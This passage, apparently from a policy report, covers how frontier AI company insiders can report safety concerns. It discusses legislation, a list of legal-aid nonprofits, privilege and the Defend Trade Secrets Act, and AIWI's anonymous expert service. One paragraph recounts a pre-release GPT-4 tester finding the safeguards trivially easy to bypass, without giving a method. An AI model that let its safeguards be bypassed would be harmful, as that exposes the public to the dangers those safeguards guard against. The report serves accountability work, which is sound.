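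Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The change of control should not hurt the bill much, since its Senate sponsors were evenly split between the parties. But the bill will still need Republican votes, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60.

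The election may matter more for Congress as a recipient. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and committees, unlike the safety institutes, can subpoena documents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI as of October, but in November some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A committee that wants evidence for a hearing will probably read an insider's report with interest, but it has political reasons to publicize what it learns and no duty to keep the author informed.

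### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, is the safety part of a larger package that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in draft in June as the Great American AI Act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would mainly require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. None of these duties involves receiving reports from staff. The June draft did contain whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and these may now be in this bill or another part of the package.

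Even without such protections, the bill could create two plausible recipients for employee reports. An office that collects incident reports from companies would be the obvious place for employees to report incidents their company left out. The verification organizations would know the models well, and the law could require them to take reports from the companies' staff. They would resemble the private design described above and raise the same concern about who chooses and pays them.

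The package could also weaken an existing channel. The June draft would override, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that included SB 53's whistleblower provisions and Congress didn't replace them, covered employees in California would lose their protection for warning about dangers that break no law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the whole package could be ready for a House vote in December. The package will also lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends.

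The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much thinner, a one-page voluntary commitment signed by Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

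The long extracts in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* don't mention reports from individual employees. The board committee is to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the auditors. The engineer's result might reach the board that way, but only if the team passed it on, and the result was originally lost in a team's summary. The accord provides a board committee and an outside expert, but not the anonymous way of reaching them that the 2024 open letter asked for.

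The signatories could easily add a reporting channel, since they have agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. A company could, for example, let staff write to its external auditor in confidence. But as long as the company hires the auditor, this would be closer to an outsourced hotline than to a regulator. Trump has also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not explain how it would work.

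### The UK's list of prescribed persons

British law already has a way to name recipients. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to a "prescribed person", a body that the government has put on an official list. Unlike most American law, the Act covers dangers to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken a rule. To be protected, workers must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the body's remit and that the information is substantially true.

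In 2025, the list included the Information Commissioner, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Health and Safety Executive, but no body specifically for AI. The AI Security Institute was not on it, so a worker who wrote to the Institute about a dangerous model would have had to meet the stricter conditions that the Act sets for disclosures to everyone else. The worker could instead have written to a member of Parliament, since MPs are on the list, but few MPs could judge a test of a model's biological capabilities.

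The Institute's lack of regulatory powers does not rule it out, since the list also includes the NSPCC, a children's charity, for concerns about child welfare. Ministers can add a body by order, without a new act of Parliament, which makes this perhaps the easiest reform available in any country with a safety institute. However, it would achieve less than it seems to, because listing gives a body no new powers to investigate and does not oblige it to reply to the worker. Most prescribed persons do have to publish yearly figures on the reports they receive.

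### Whistleblowers as a check on treaties

If governments ever agree to limit AI development, each will want to know whether the others are complying. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists whistleblowers among ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centres, along with satellite imagery, energy monitoring and inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also includes whistleblower programmes among its methods, alongside security features in chips and separate devices that monitor the chips.

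Insiders can supply information that the other methods miss. Satellite images may reveal a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one, which someone who works there may know. Whistleblowers also do not depend on the same hardware as the chip-based methods, so a state that found a way round the chips would still risk being reported by its own staff.

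The recipient would be an international body or a foreign government, so the insider's own state might treat the report as espionage. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act names an international recipient. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this problem in his work on nuclear disarmament and proposed that a treaty oblige states to make such reporting a legal right and duty of their citizens. A state that intended to cheat could pass that law and still frighten its scientists into silence. A lack of reports would therefore be weak evidence of compliance, although inspectors could use a detailed report to decide where to look.

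### The case against a special body

Opponents can argue that a dedicated recipient would collect trade secrets, endanger national security, attract trivial or malicious reports and duplicate offices that already exist. Each objection has some merit.

Companies have reason to fear for their trade secrets, since a report could describe research that cost a great deal of money. LawAI's answer is to protect only reports made to a designated office. But if that office were slow or under political pressure, an insider would have no other protected way to report, which seems to outweigh the benefit to companies. A milder safeguard would be to extend an existing rule. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authorization already commit a crime, and Congress could apply the same rule to a private recipient.

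The security objection is harder to answer, because an office that held reports about dangerous capabilities and weak defences at every major developer would be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. In 2023, hackers based in China broke into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, whose department contains both the Bureau of Industry and Security and the American safety institute. A recipient can reduce the damage from a breach by asking insiders to describe a document and say where it is, instead of sending a copy, and by examining the details on the developer's premises. Examining them there requires the power to demand access, which is another reason to prefer a regulator. National security is also a reason to have a recipient, since the federal bill covers reports of lapses that would let a foreign power steal a model, and somebody has to be able to receive those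 reports securely.

The office is likely to receive trivial reports if its remit is too wide. The federal bill defines artificial intelligence so broadly that it covers machine learning in almost any business. That breadth may be right for a law against retaliation, but an office that took every complaint within the definition would spend most of its time on products such as recruitment software. Its remit should cover only severe risks from frontier models.

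Ganz and Koch want the law to protect people who report whatever their motive, even malice, because employers often use motive to defeat valid claims. A resentful employee can still be right about a dangerous model. Their proposed test is whether someone with similar expertise would have believed the report in the same circumstances. The office would still have to check the facts before acting, and the company should have a chance to answer.

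The objection that a new recipient would duplicate existing channels is right about an office with no powers. An American insider can already write to the Attorney General, the SEC or a member of Congress, but none of them combines technical knowledge of frontier models with clear authority over dangers that break no law. An office with no powers would also lack that combination. The objection is much weaker against a reporting desk inside an existing regulator, provided the law also lets that regulator act when a model is dangerous but the company has broken no rule.

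## Nonprofits and law firms that represent AI insiders

AI insiders in the United States have no single obvious office where they can report a dangerous model, so deciding where to report one takes legal work. Several nonprofits do this work for free, and some private firms take AI cases. Other groups only refer people to lawyers.

### Who represents and who refers

AIWI, which started in early 2024 under the name OAISIS, is a project of the German support group Whistleblower-Netzwerk. It does not represent anyone, but it helps people choose an organization. It asks them to leave out every detail of their concern because, according to its *Contact Hub*, the conversation is not privileged and could surface in later legal proceedings.

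Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) comes closest to a specialist law office for AI safety. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator, founded it in 2024. Its lawyers give free, privileged advice, and its defence fund pays for outside lawyers. According to *LASST*, AIWI's guide to the fund, relatives and journalists who support a whistleblower can also apply. It is unclear whether the fund is still open. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, marked it inactive in April 2026, but AIWI's guide still explains how to apply. The directory may be wrong, but insiders should check with LASST.

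Psst and the Government Accountability Project differ most over dangers that break no law. Psst takes concerns about legal conduct that the public or a regulator ought to know about, and AIWI's *Psst*, a profile of the group, puts almost everything in AI in that category. The Government Accountability Project declines cases with no legal dimension, according to AIWI's *Government Accountability Project*. The engineer with the missing test result would therefore do better to start with Psst or LASST, unless there is already an arguable breach of SB 53.

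The Signals Network is strongest at working with the media, and can also arrange safe housing. Whistleblower Aid represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal documents, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. The National Whistleblower Center mainly campaigns, educates and refers people to lawyers. Stephen Kohn helped found it in 1988 and chairs its board without pay, according to the Tech Worker Handbook. He is also a founding partner of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which is relevant to anyone the Center refers to that firm.

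Most of the entries below rest on what the organizations say about themselves.

| Organization | Founded | Services | Who is eligible | Where its lawyers may practise | What it does not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI | 2024 | Referral, access to technical experts, policy work | AI insiders | Not applicable | Represent anyone |
| Psst | 2024 | Legal advice, media work, some funding | Tech and government insiders, worldwide | California, New York, Washington DC | Classified matters, individual labour disputes |
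| The Signals Network | 2017 | Legal help, media work, security, counselling | Insiders in tech, healthcare, business and government | Takes US and some foreign cases | Pay long-term living costs |
| LASST | 2024 | Legal advice, grants for legal costs | AI insiders and their supporters | US legal issues only | Pay for living costs, security or therapy |
| Whistleblower Aid | 2017 | Legal representation | Insiders in tech, government and national security | United States; abroad with co-counsel | Act alone in foreign cases |
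| Government Accountability Project | By 1978 | Representation, litigation, investigation | Corporate and government whistleblowers in the US | Maryland, Washington DC, Florida | Anonymous intake, cases with no legal dimension |
| National Whistleblower Center | 1988 | Advocacy, education, referral | Whistleblowers in any field | Not applicable | Act as the client's lawyer |

Where a lawyer is admitted matters because most frontier developers are headquartered in California. A lawyer admitted only in Maryland can advise on federal law, but normally needs the court's permission and a local colleague to appear in a Californian court. Psst's *About Us* lists two lawyers on its staff. The one admitted in California, co-founder Jennifer Gibson, is based in the United Kingdom.

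### What private firms add

Private firms bring more litigators and long experience with government award programmes. Mary Inman of Whistleblower Partners, who sits on Psst's board, has represented whistleblowers for 30 years, including before the SEC. But these firms often work for a share of the client's award, which suits securities cases but does little for an engineer whose warning cannot lead to a fine.

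Lawyers also differ on the prospects of clients who report a danger that breaks no law. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, written the week of the 2024 open letter, Kohn said that about 45 states, including California, have a "public policy exception" that lets workers sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, even where no whistleblower statute applies. Kohn thought it should cover someone with a valid concern about a catastrophe. Law professor Geoffrey Rapp was less hopeful, but he was talking about federal law.

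Kohn's route is narrow because California courts require the public policy to rest on a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation. The engineer's lawyer would therefore have to find a written rule that the dismissal goes against. SB 53 may have made that easier by putting the state's concern about catastrophic risk into law.

### One case, from first message to closed file

Suppose the engineer decides to get a lawyer, with three weeks left before the release.

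The organizations ask for very different amounts of information in a first message. LASST asks for a very high-level description, sent from a new ProtonMail account, that leaves out anything that might breach a duty to the employer. The Signals Network wants a short timeline, the kind of help needed and the client's goal, according to AIWI. Psst asks for details of the case, but no documents, through its encrypted Safe. According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, the Safe can hold a report until another one matches it, so an insider who wants to speak to a lawyer at once must tick a box. Whistleblower Aid's *SecureDrop*, an anonymous submission system, lets an insider write without giving a name while the group decides whether it can help. The Government Accountability Project's *online intake application* has fields for a name and street address, and anyone who already has a lawyer must upload that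 lawyer's consent.

To limit how many people know about a case, AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* recommends approaching one organization at a time unless the case is urgent. Three weeks is urgent, so the engineer could reasonably write to two groups and tell each about the other. At this stage the organization decides whether to go further, and the engineer can stop by not replying. American lawyers owe confidentiality even to people who only ask about hiring them, and Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* includes a notice that privilege covers the firm's intake form.

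Before hearing the substance of an engineer's concern, a lawyer has to check for conflicts of interest, such as whether the office already represents the company or anyone else whose interests clash with the engineer's. The lawyer needs names to do this. An anonymous engineer can name the employer, which is enough to show whether the company is a client, but not whether the office already advises a colleague involved in the matter, such as one who wrote a misleading summary. A lawyer who finds a conflict must usually decline without explaining why, because the explanation would expose another client. Large commercial firms are more likely to have this problem, since AI developers are valuable clients.

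If there is no conflict of interest, the lawyer offers an engagement letter that says who the client is, what work the lawyer will do and how either of them can end the arrangement. The engineer should check whether it covers only the report or also a lawsuit over retaliation, because a nonprofit that helps write a four-page letter to the Attorney General has not necessarily agreed to three years of litigation. The engineer decides whether to sign and can dismiss the lawyer at any time. The lawyer can also withdraw, but usually needs the judge's permission once a case is in court.

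The lawyer then reads the client's employment contract, confidentiality agreement and any terms attached to shares. Part of a frightening clause may be void. Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain have contracts that forbid them from ever criticizing the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October 2026 that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, although existing contracts remain unchanged. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids such a clause to the extent that it would prevent a legally protected disclosure. A lawyer could explain that the clause cannot block a protected report to a regulator but might still apply to a hostile interview about the company's products.

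Company policies can be as risky for insiders as contracts. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni wrote that the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company faulted how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

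Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Because of the dispute, the engineer's lawyer has reason to ask which outside conversations the company has authorized, and whether it did so in writing. SB 53 also does not include evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, so a worried employee who tells an evaluator more than the job allows may have no protection under that law.

An engineer's lawyer explains who could receive the report, and the engineer chooses, because American professional rules leave the aims of a case to the client. The lawyer can consult a technical expert and keep the conversation privileged if the expert is helping the lawyer give legal advice. According to AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, AIWI will introduce the engineer's lawyers to experts it has already found, where the law permits. The introduction does not make the engineer's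 earlier exchanges with those experts privileged.

Stopping here is also sensible if the expert concludes that a later run explains the omission, or if the engineer decides that the risk is too great. Either way, the lawyer must normally keep the matter secret, but clients may not expect one exception. The American Bar Association's model rules, which states adopt with changes, allow a lawyer to reveal a client's information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. California's version covers only criminal acts. One missing test result would probably not meet either standard. A client who knows of something closer to a weapon being prepared should ask about the exception before describing what they know.

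The lawyer writes the report, separating what the engineer saw from what the engineer inferred, and matches each fact to the relevant part of the law. The engineer checks the report and decides whether to send it. Once the report is delivered, the engineer has little control over what happens next. The engineer can decline further interviews unless someone issues a subpoena, but cannot take back the information. The Attorney General alone decides whether to investigate.

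If the company retaliates by firing the engineer, the lawyer has to move quickly because some deadlines are short. A complaint under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, must normally reach the Labor Department within 180 days. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to list their shares. Those listings would extend the law to more staff at frontier AI companies.

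SB 53 may be less useful for recovering damages than its burden of proof suggests. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg of the law firm Katz Banks Kumin criticize it for not explicitly letting whistleblowers recover compensation for economic harm or emotional distress. A whistleblower can still ask for damages, but a careful lawyer would also bring a claim under an older California law if the facts allow.

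AIWI estimates that legal fees in a retaliation case usually run from $20,000 to $200,000. LASST can help only with legal costs, while Psst and The Signals Network can also pay for therapy, security and some living expenses. The client decides whether to sue and whether to settle. The lawyer closes the file after finishing the work described in the engagement letter, which may be long before any investigation ends, but must still keep the client's information confidential.

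### Caseloads and results

All the published caseload figures are self-reported, and none counts frontier AI cases separately. The Signals Network reports about 40 cases in a year, a third of them (roughly 13) in tech. Whistleblower Aid says about half its cases are in tech but gives no total. Protect, a British advice charity, handles around 3,000 cases a year from every kind of workplace.

The Government Accountability Project claims to have defended more than 8,000 whistleblowers over more than 40 years, or fewer than 200 a year. It has about 30 staff. AIWI gives the same 8,000 for both the organization and its legal director, Tom Devine, personally, so the number probably includes many cases of brief advice. AIWI also describes Devine as "undefeated since 2006", but that record can't be judged without knowing how many cases he took to a decision and how many he settled.

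These nonprofits have few public cases involving AI. Psst helped Holly Alpine, a former Microsoft employee, expose the company's AI contracts with the oil industry, but that case concerned the climate and had little to do with dangerous capabilities. The best-known clients of Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network came from Facebook, Twitter and Uber. No nonprofit in the table appears to have publicly claimed a case about a frontier model's capabilities or a suppressed safety test. They may well have handled some, since a confidential report can succeed without becoming public.

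AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and published 22, six named and 16 anonymous. It could confirm legal support in only three of the named cases, which it considers an undercount. All six named cases led to some change at the company. Three of the six whistleblowers later founded organizations, and one still works for the same company. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

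Those results cannot show how often whistleblowing works, because AIWI chose only cases that had already become public. The review also does not compare people who had lawyers with people who did not. The better argument for early legal advice is that an insider acting alone can easily report to a recipient the law does not cover. AIWI recommends seeing a lawyer even before raising a concern inside the company.

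### Staff groups

AI staff also organized among themselves in 2026, but their groups serve a different purpose. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The Irish Times describes the coalition as an effort to win "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

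A group like this can do things that a lawyer cannot. A company can easily overrule one engineer who objects to a release, but it may hesitate if forty say they will stop work on it. The group can also tell a newcomer whether others share their concern. But members do not owe one another a lawyer's duty of loyalty, and some may end up on opposite sides of a dispute. Privilege does not cover their messages either, so a court could order a member to hand them over.

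In the 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary. The group is broad and includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. That breadth makes the statement persuasive in Washington, but it also means that an engineer who signed could want to report a decision made by an executive who signed too.

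A trade union is closer to a representative because it can bargain for its members and support them in disputes with their employer. Google DeepMind's staff in Britain decided to unionize in May 2026, partly over the supply of AI tools to militaries. Unions remain rare elsewhere in the industry. According to Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, only 1.3% of workers in US professional and technical services belong to one. American labour law protects many employees who act together over working conditions, even without a union. It is much less clear that this protection covers warnings about the harm a model could do to the public. The law also excludes supervisors, who may include many senior researchers.

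An insider can use both kinds of help. Seeing a lawyer before deciding what to tell colleagues is safest, because anyone who hears the details could become a witness.

### Where the help runs out

Few of these lawyers know much about AI. The Government Accountability Project has no strong background in it, and AIWI concedes that most support organizations have no AI experts on staff. Outside experts can fill much of the gap, because the lawyer needs to understand only one test and why it matters, but getting their help takes time, and the engineer has three weeks. The small number of lawyers may be a more serious constraint. Psst's legal fellows, whom Psst does not pay, field initial requests and help manage cases. A dozen urgent requests after one incident could overwhelm an office with two lawyers.

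AI specialists are even scarcer outside the United States. LASST does not handle foreign legal issues. Protect advises people in Britain, and Whistleblower-Netzwerk gives free legal advice in Germany, but neither specializes in AI. In Australia, the Human Rights Law Centre's *WBP Intake Form* (2025) lets whistleblowers ask for help by post or encrypted email, and they can pause and return to it later. The Signals Network and Psst accept foreign cases but may need a local lawyer for them. An engineer in Paris who wants to use the AI Office's tool would probably need advice on both EU and French law, but AIWI's directory lists no organization based in France.

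Insiders who do classified work cannot use most of these organizations. Psst does not take cases that involve classified information, and LASST tells applicants not to include any in a first message. An insider who gives classified information to a lawyer without clearance may commit a crime. WHISPeR, a US programme led by the lawyer Jesselyn Radack, represents national security whistleblowers for free, and Whistleblower Aid also works in that field. But having a lawyer does not make an unlawful disclosure lawful. Daniel Hale, one of WHISPeR's clients, went to prison for leaking documents about drone strikes. These risks now matter to AI staff because Google announced a classified AI deal with the Pentagon in April 2026. Anyone on such a project should speak to a national security lawyer before describing the concern to anyone else, and should leave classified details out of the first conversation.

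Foreign staff who are dismissed may have to leave the US long before a retaliation lawsuit is decided. A worker on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled staff, depends on an employer's sponsorship. After a dismissal, the worker normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The lawsuit can continue from abroad, but a reinstatement order two years later cannot undo the disruption of having left. AIWI's comparison of the three defence funds includes therapy, security and help with a change of career, but not immigration advice. An insider on such a visa should therefore see an immigration lawyer before making a report, while there is still time to look for another sponsor.

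## Confidential advice before any disclosure

Pre-disclosure advice is legal or technical advice taken before deciding whether to report anything. An engineer who cannot tell whether a test result matters has good reason to seek it, but asking may itself breach a contract. It is hard to get from one person, because a lawyer can usually be told the secret details but may not understand them, and outside experts usually should not be told.

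### Insiders who are not sure

About half of the frontier AI staff who answered an anonymous AIWI survey had little confidence in their ability to judge a risk. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, reported this in August 2025 on *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI recruited respondents through its own network and a public call, so they may not be typical. Koch said a senior safety employee at one company rated this uncertainty as an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated it lower, though he warned that the sample was small.

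The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had faced the problem himself. In late 2022 he was one of about two dozen outsiders testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and he found the safety measures trivially easy to bypass. By his account, OpenAI's staff would not answer his questions, so he asked friends in AI safety whether he was right to worry. One suggested he go to the board, and he did. OpenAI then removed him from the programme on the grounds that he had talked to people outside the company. It was never clear whether a confidentiality agreement bound him.

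A few weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Labenz realized that the company had better safeguards than it had shown him. His friends had not known about them either. Outside advisers can say whether a fact would be worrying on its own, but they seldom know what else the company has done.

### A legal question and a technical one

Insiders need a lawyer to tell them whether they may disclose a concern and to whom, and someone who understands the test to tell them whether the result is dangerous. They easily confuse these two questions, and an expert who is eager to help can add to the confusion by asking for a document the insider has no right to share. AIWI's rules forbid its experts from advising anyone to break a contract.

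To judge whether the engineer's belief is reasonable enough for SB 53, a lawyer needs some idea of what the test showed. The belief doesn't have to be certain, so the engineer doesn't need an expert to confirm the danger before reporting it, although a supportive opinion would help if the company later called the report baseless.

### Third Opinion, step by step

On 12 December 2024, AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched Third Opinion, a free service that helps people evaluate the technical side of a concern about frontier AI (OAISIS, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, 2024). It is meant for people whose concern is not yet public and who are afraid to approach experts directly.

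According to *Third Opinion*, AIWI's own guide to the service, the insider first writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that would identify them or their employer. They submit it through a web form that opens only over Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. The form gives them login details, which they have to use every day or two to check for a reply because AIWI keeps no email address and cannot send notifications.

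AIWI then arranges a call using anonymous calling software, with the camera off and no real names. On the call, AIWI and the insider refine the question and decide which experts to ask. The insider can suggest people, and AIWI recruits others to suit the question. AIWI asks what type of organization the insider works for, to check for conflicts of interest, but not its name.

Experts must accept AIWI's terms before they see the question. They promise not to share the question, the answers or the fact that either came through Third Opinion. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions. By default the insider does not learn who the experts are, but the insider can refuse to let AIWI send the question to anyone it has not named.

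The experts may also take part in a Delphi round, in which each answers separately, sees the others' anonymized answers and can then revise their own. *Launching Third Opinion*, AIWI's post introducing the service, offered this if there was enough time and everyone agreed. AIWI's later guide does not mention it, so it may no longer be available. Larger Delphi studies can also show participants how widely the group disagrees and where their own answer falls (i2Insights, 2026), but such statistics mean little with two or three experts. The engineer would learn more from the reasons an expert gives for changing their mind.

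The insider can stop at any point without giving a reason. If the answers are not reassuring, AIWI can introduce the insider to a support organization whose lawyers can hear the confidential details. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI illustrates the process with an invented employee, Tom, whose company does not publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether "my lab" should publish them. After the call, his question is what should determine whether a lab publishes its evaluations, and what leading labs have done publicly. Researchers answer over the next three weeks, and Tom uses their answers to persuade his team to change its policy without ever having to make a report.

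### What the terms cannot promise

AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. It also says it cannot guarantee anonymity, since much depends on the insider's own device and habits. It promises never to share a question without consent, but this covers only voluntary sharing. *Launching Third Opinion* concedes that a court could force AIWI to hand over any conversation it has not yet deleted. The possibility of a court order is the best reason to follow the ban on confidential details.

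The experts' promise also has limits. They may use a question to inform their own research and publications, provided nobody could tell that a conversation through Third Opinion had inspired them. AIWI says a stricter rule would be unworkable because a suitable expert is probably already studying the subject. That is fair, but the looser rule is riskier for an insider with a very unusual concern, since a paper on the same subject a few months later might make the employer suspicious. If an expert broke the promise, an anonymous insider could hardly sue without giving their name.

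AIWI does not appear to have published how many people have used Third Opinion, how long answers take or how often they settle a concern. Having few users would not necessarily mean the service had failed. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that perhaps a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems. The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* reports that requests to that group for help more than tripled in 2025, but those requests came from many sectors.

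### What a lawyer can hear

In the United States, legal privilege covers a confidential talk with a lawyer even if the engineer has not decided what to do and never makes a report. It protects the conversation but not the facts discussed in it, so a court could still make the engineer testify about what the test showed, though not about what they told the lawyer. Giving the lawyer a copy of an existing test report does not make the report privileged. Clients can also lose the privilege by repeating the advice to other people, and it does not cover advice sought to commit a crime or fraud. An engineer can therefore ask whether copying a document would be lawful, but a request for help stealing it would not be privileged.

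The engineer also needs their own lawyer. Under *Upjohn v. United States*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision, privilege over an employee's conversation with the company's lawyers belongs to the company, which can waive it and use what the employee said. OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, so an engineer who asks that team for advice is consulting lawyers who represent OpenAI.

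The Signals Network says more of its clients are using AI tools to write their first emails and case summaries, and warns that entering sensitive details could have legal consequences. AI staff face a particular risk because an engineer who used their own employer's chatbot would be sending the concern to the company. AIWI suggests using an open model that runs on the insider's own computer instead.

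### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees, contractors and consultants immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for confidential disclosures to a lawyer. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and they cannot claim punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from an employee whose agreement omits it. The engineer may therefore find the immunity described in their own contract.

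Because the immunity requires a suspected violation of law, the engineer could begin without revealing secrets, saying only that a company may have left a safety result out of a release decision. The lawyer could then check this against the company's published safety framework. If the omission may breach SB 53, the engineer can describe the result to help investigate the possible breach. If they have no reason to suspect a violation, the company would still look foolish suing over a private talk with a lawyer, but the engineer should ask how much detail the lawyer needs.

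The Act does not excuse unlawful access to files, and it does not expressly rule out a claim for breach of contract. It also does not always end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it could not yet tell which documents he had taken or whether he meant to use them only to investigate a violation. The court also ordered him to return the documents. Describing a report from memory is much safer for an engineer than taking a copy.

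### Bringing an expert inside the privilege

If the engineer talks directly to a technical expert, a court can order the expert to testify, even if the expert has signed AIWI's terms. Attorney-client privilege may protect what the engineer says if the lawyer hires the expert. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that privilege could cover what a client told an accountant who was helping the client's lawyer give legal advice, much as it would cover what the client told an interpreter. Privilege did not apply if the client wanted the accountant's own advice. The lawyer should therefore hire the expert in writing, ask the questions and receive the answers. Privilege might not cover a separate conversation in which the engineer asks the expert whether to be worried.

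In England, by contrast, privilege usually covers a lawyer's exchanges with an outside expert only when litigation is under way or reasonably in prospect. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London who just wants an expert's help understanding a result may not be able to rely on privilege.

The Act's trade-secret immunity provision mentions disclosures to officials and lawyers, but not a lawyer's disclosure to an expert. It is unclear whether the immunity covers that disclosure, so a careful lawyer would tell the expert no more than necessary and ask for a confidentiality agreement. The expert would still get far more detail than Third Opinion allows.

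### The engineer's question

Here is the question the engineer would like to ask, with an invented company name and invented results:

> I test models for biological risk at Larkfield AI. Our next model comes out in three weeks. With its safeguards switched off, it solved 31 of 40 problems that normally need an expert in biological weapons. The previous model solved 12. The summary for the people deciding on release omits these results, and three colleagues have objected in writing. How serious is this?

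Almost every sentence contains a secret or a clue to the author. The obvious repair is to remove the company, the numbers and the date:

> When is it acceptable to leave a biological-risk result out of the summary for the people who decide on a model's release?

This still fails AIWI's test, which is to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question and ask whether they could work out where it came from. Only twelve people opened the report that week, and any of them who saw this version would recognize the omission. The engineer has to remove that as well:

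> How should a developer decide which dangerous-capability test results to include in a summary for the people who approve a release? What would be well below good practice?

This version is probably safe to send. It is also a much less useful question.

| What the engineer removed | What the expert can no longer judge |
|---|---|
| The kind of problems in the test | Whether solving them would help someone build a weapon or only shows textbook knowledge |
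| The scores of both models | How big the change is and whether chance could explain it |
| The fact that the safeguards were off | Whether members of the public could get the same help |
| The release date | How urgent the problem is |
| The omission and the objections | Whether someone may be hiding the result |

An expert given only the scores could have seen that chance is very unlikely to explain a rise from 12 to 31 out of 40, and moved on to other explanations, such as the answers having leaked into the model's training data. Without the scores, the expert can only describe what a developer ought to do. They might say that a company can leave out a striking result if it has found and recorded an error in the test, but should otherwise include it in the summary with a note on its weaknesses.

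The engineer then has to apply this answer on their own. The answer is useful if they already know whether anyone found an error. If they don't, they now know what to look for, but opening files outside their normal work could give the company a reason to dismiss them.

Follow-up questions can recover some of the lost detail, but each answer adds to the risk of identifying the engineer. Forty people could open the test report. If each new fact rules out half of those who remain, six facts are enough to single out one person. Before answering a question, the engineer should therefore consider what the answer would reveal when combined with everything they have already said.

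### Is the advice worth having?

A question stripped of this much detail will get an unreliable answer if it asks for a verdict on a particular model. A Delphi round would not help much, because experts who all lack the same fact can easily agree on the same mistake. Third Opinion is better at questions about standards, such as whether a clause in an exit agreement is normal, where the answer depends little on secret facts. Labenz thinks the service would have let him check his concerns without giving OpenAI its stated reason for removing him. He is not a neutral judge, since he has donated to AIWI and helped it raise money. He also accepts that OpenAI might have removed him anyway for going over his managers' heads. The experts would have known nothing about the safeguards OpenAI had not shown him.

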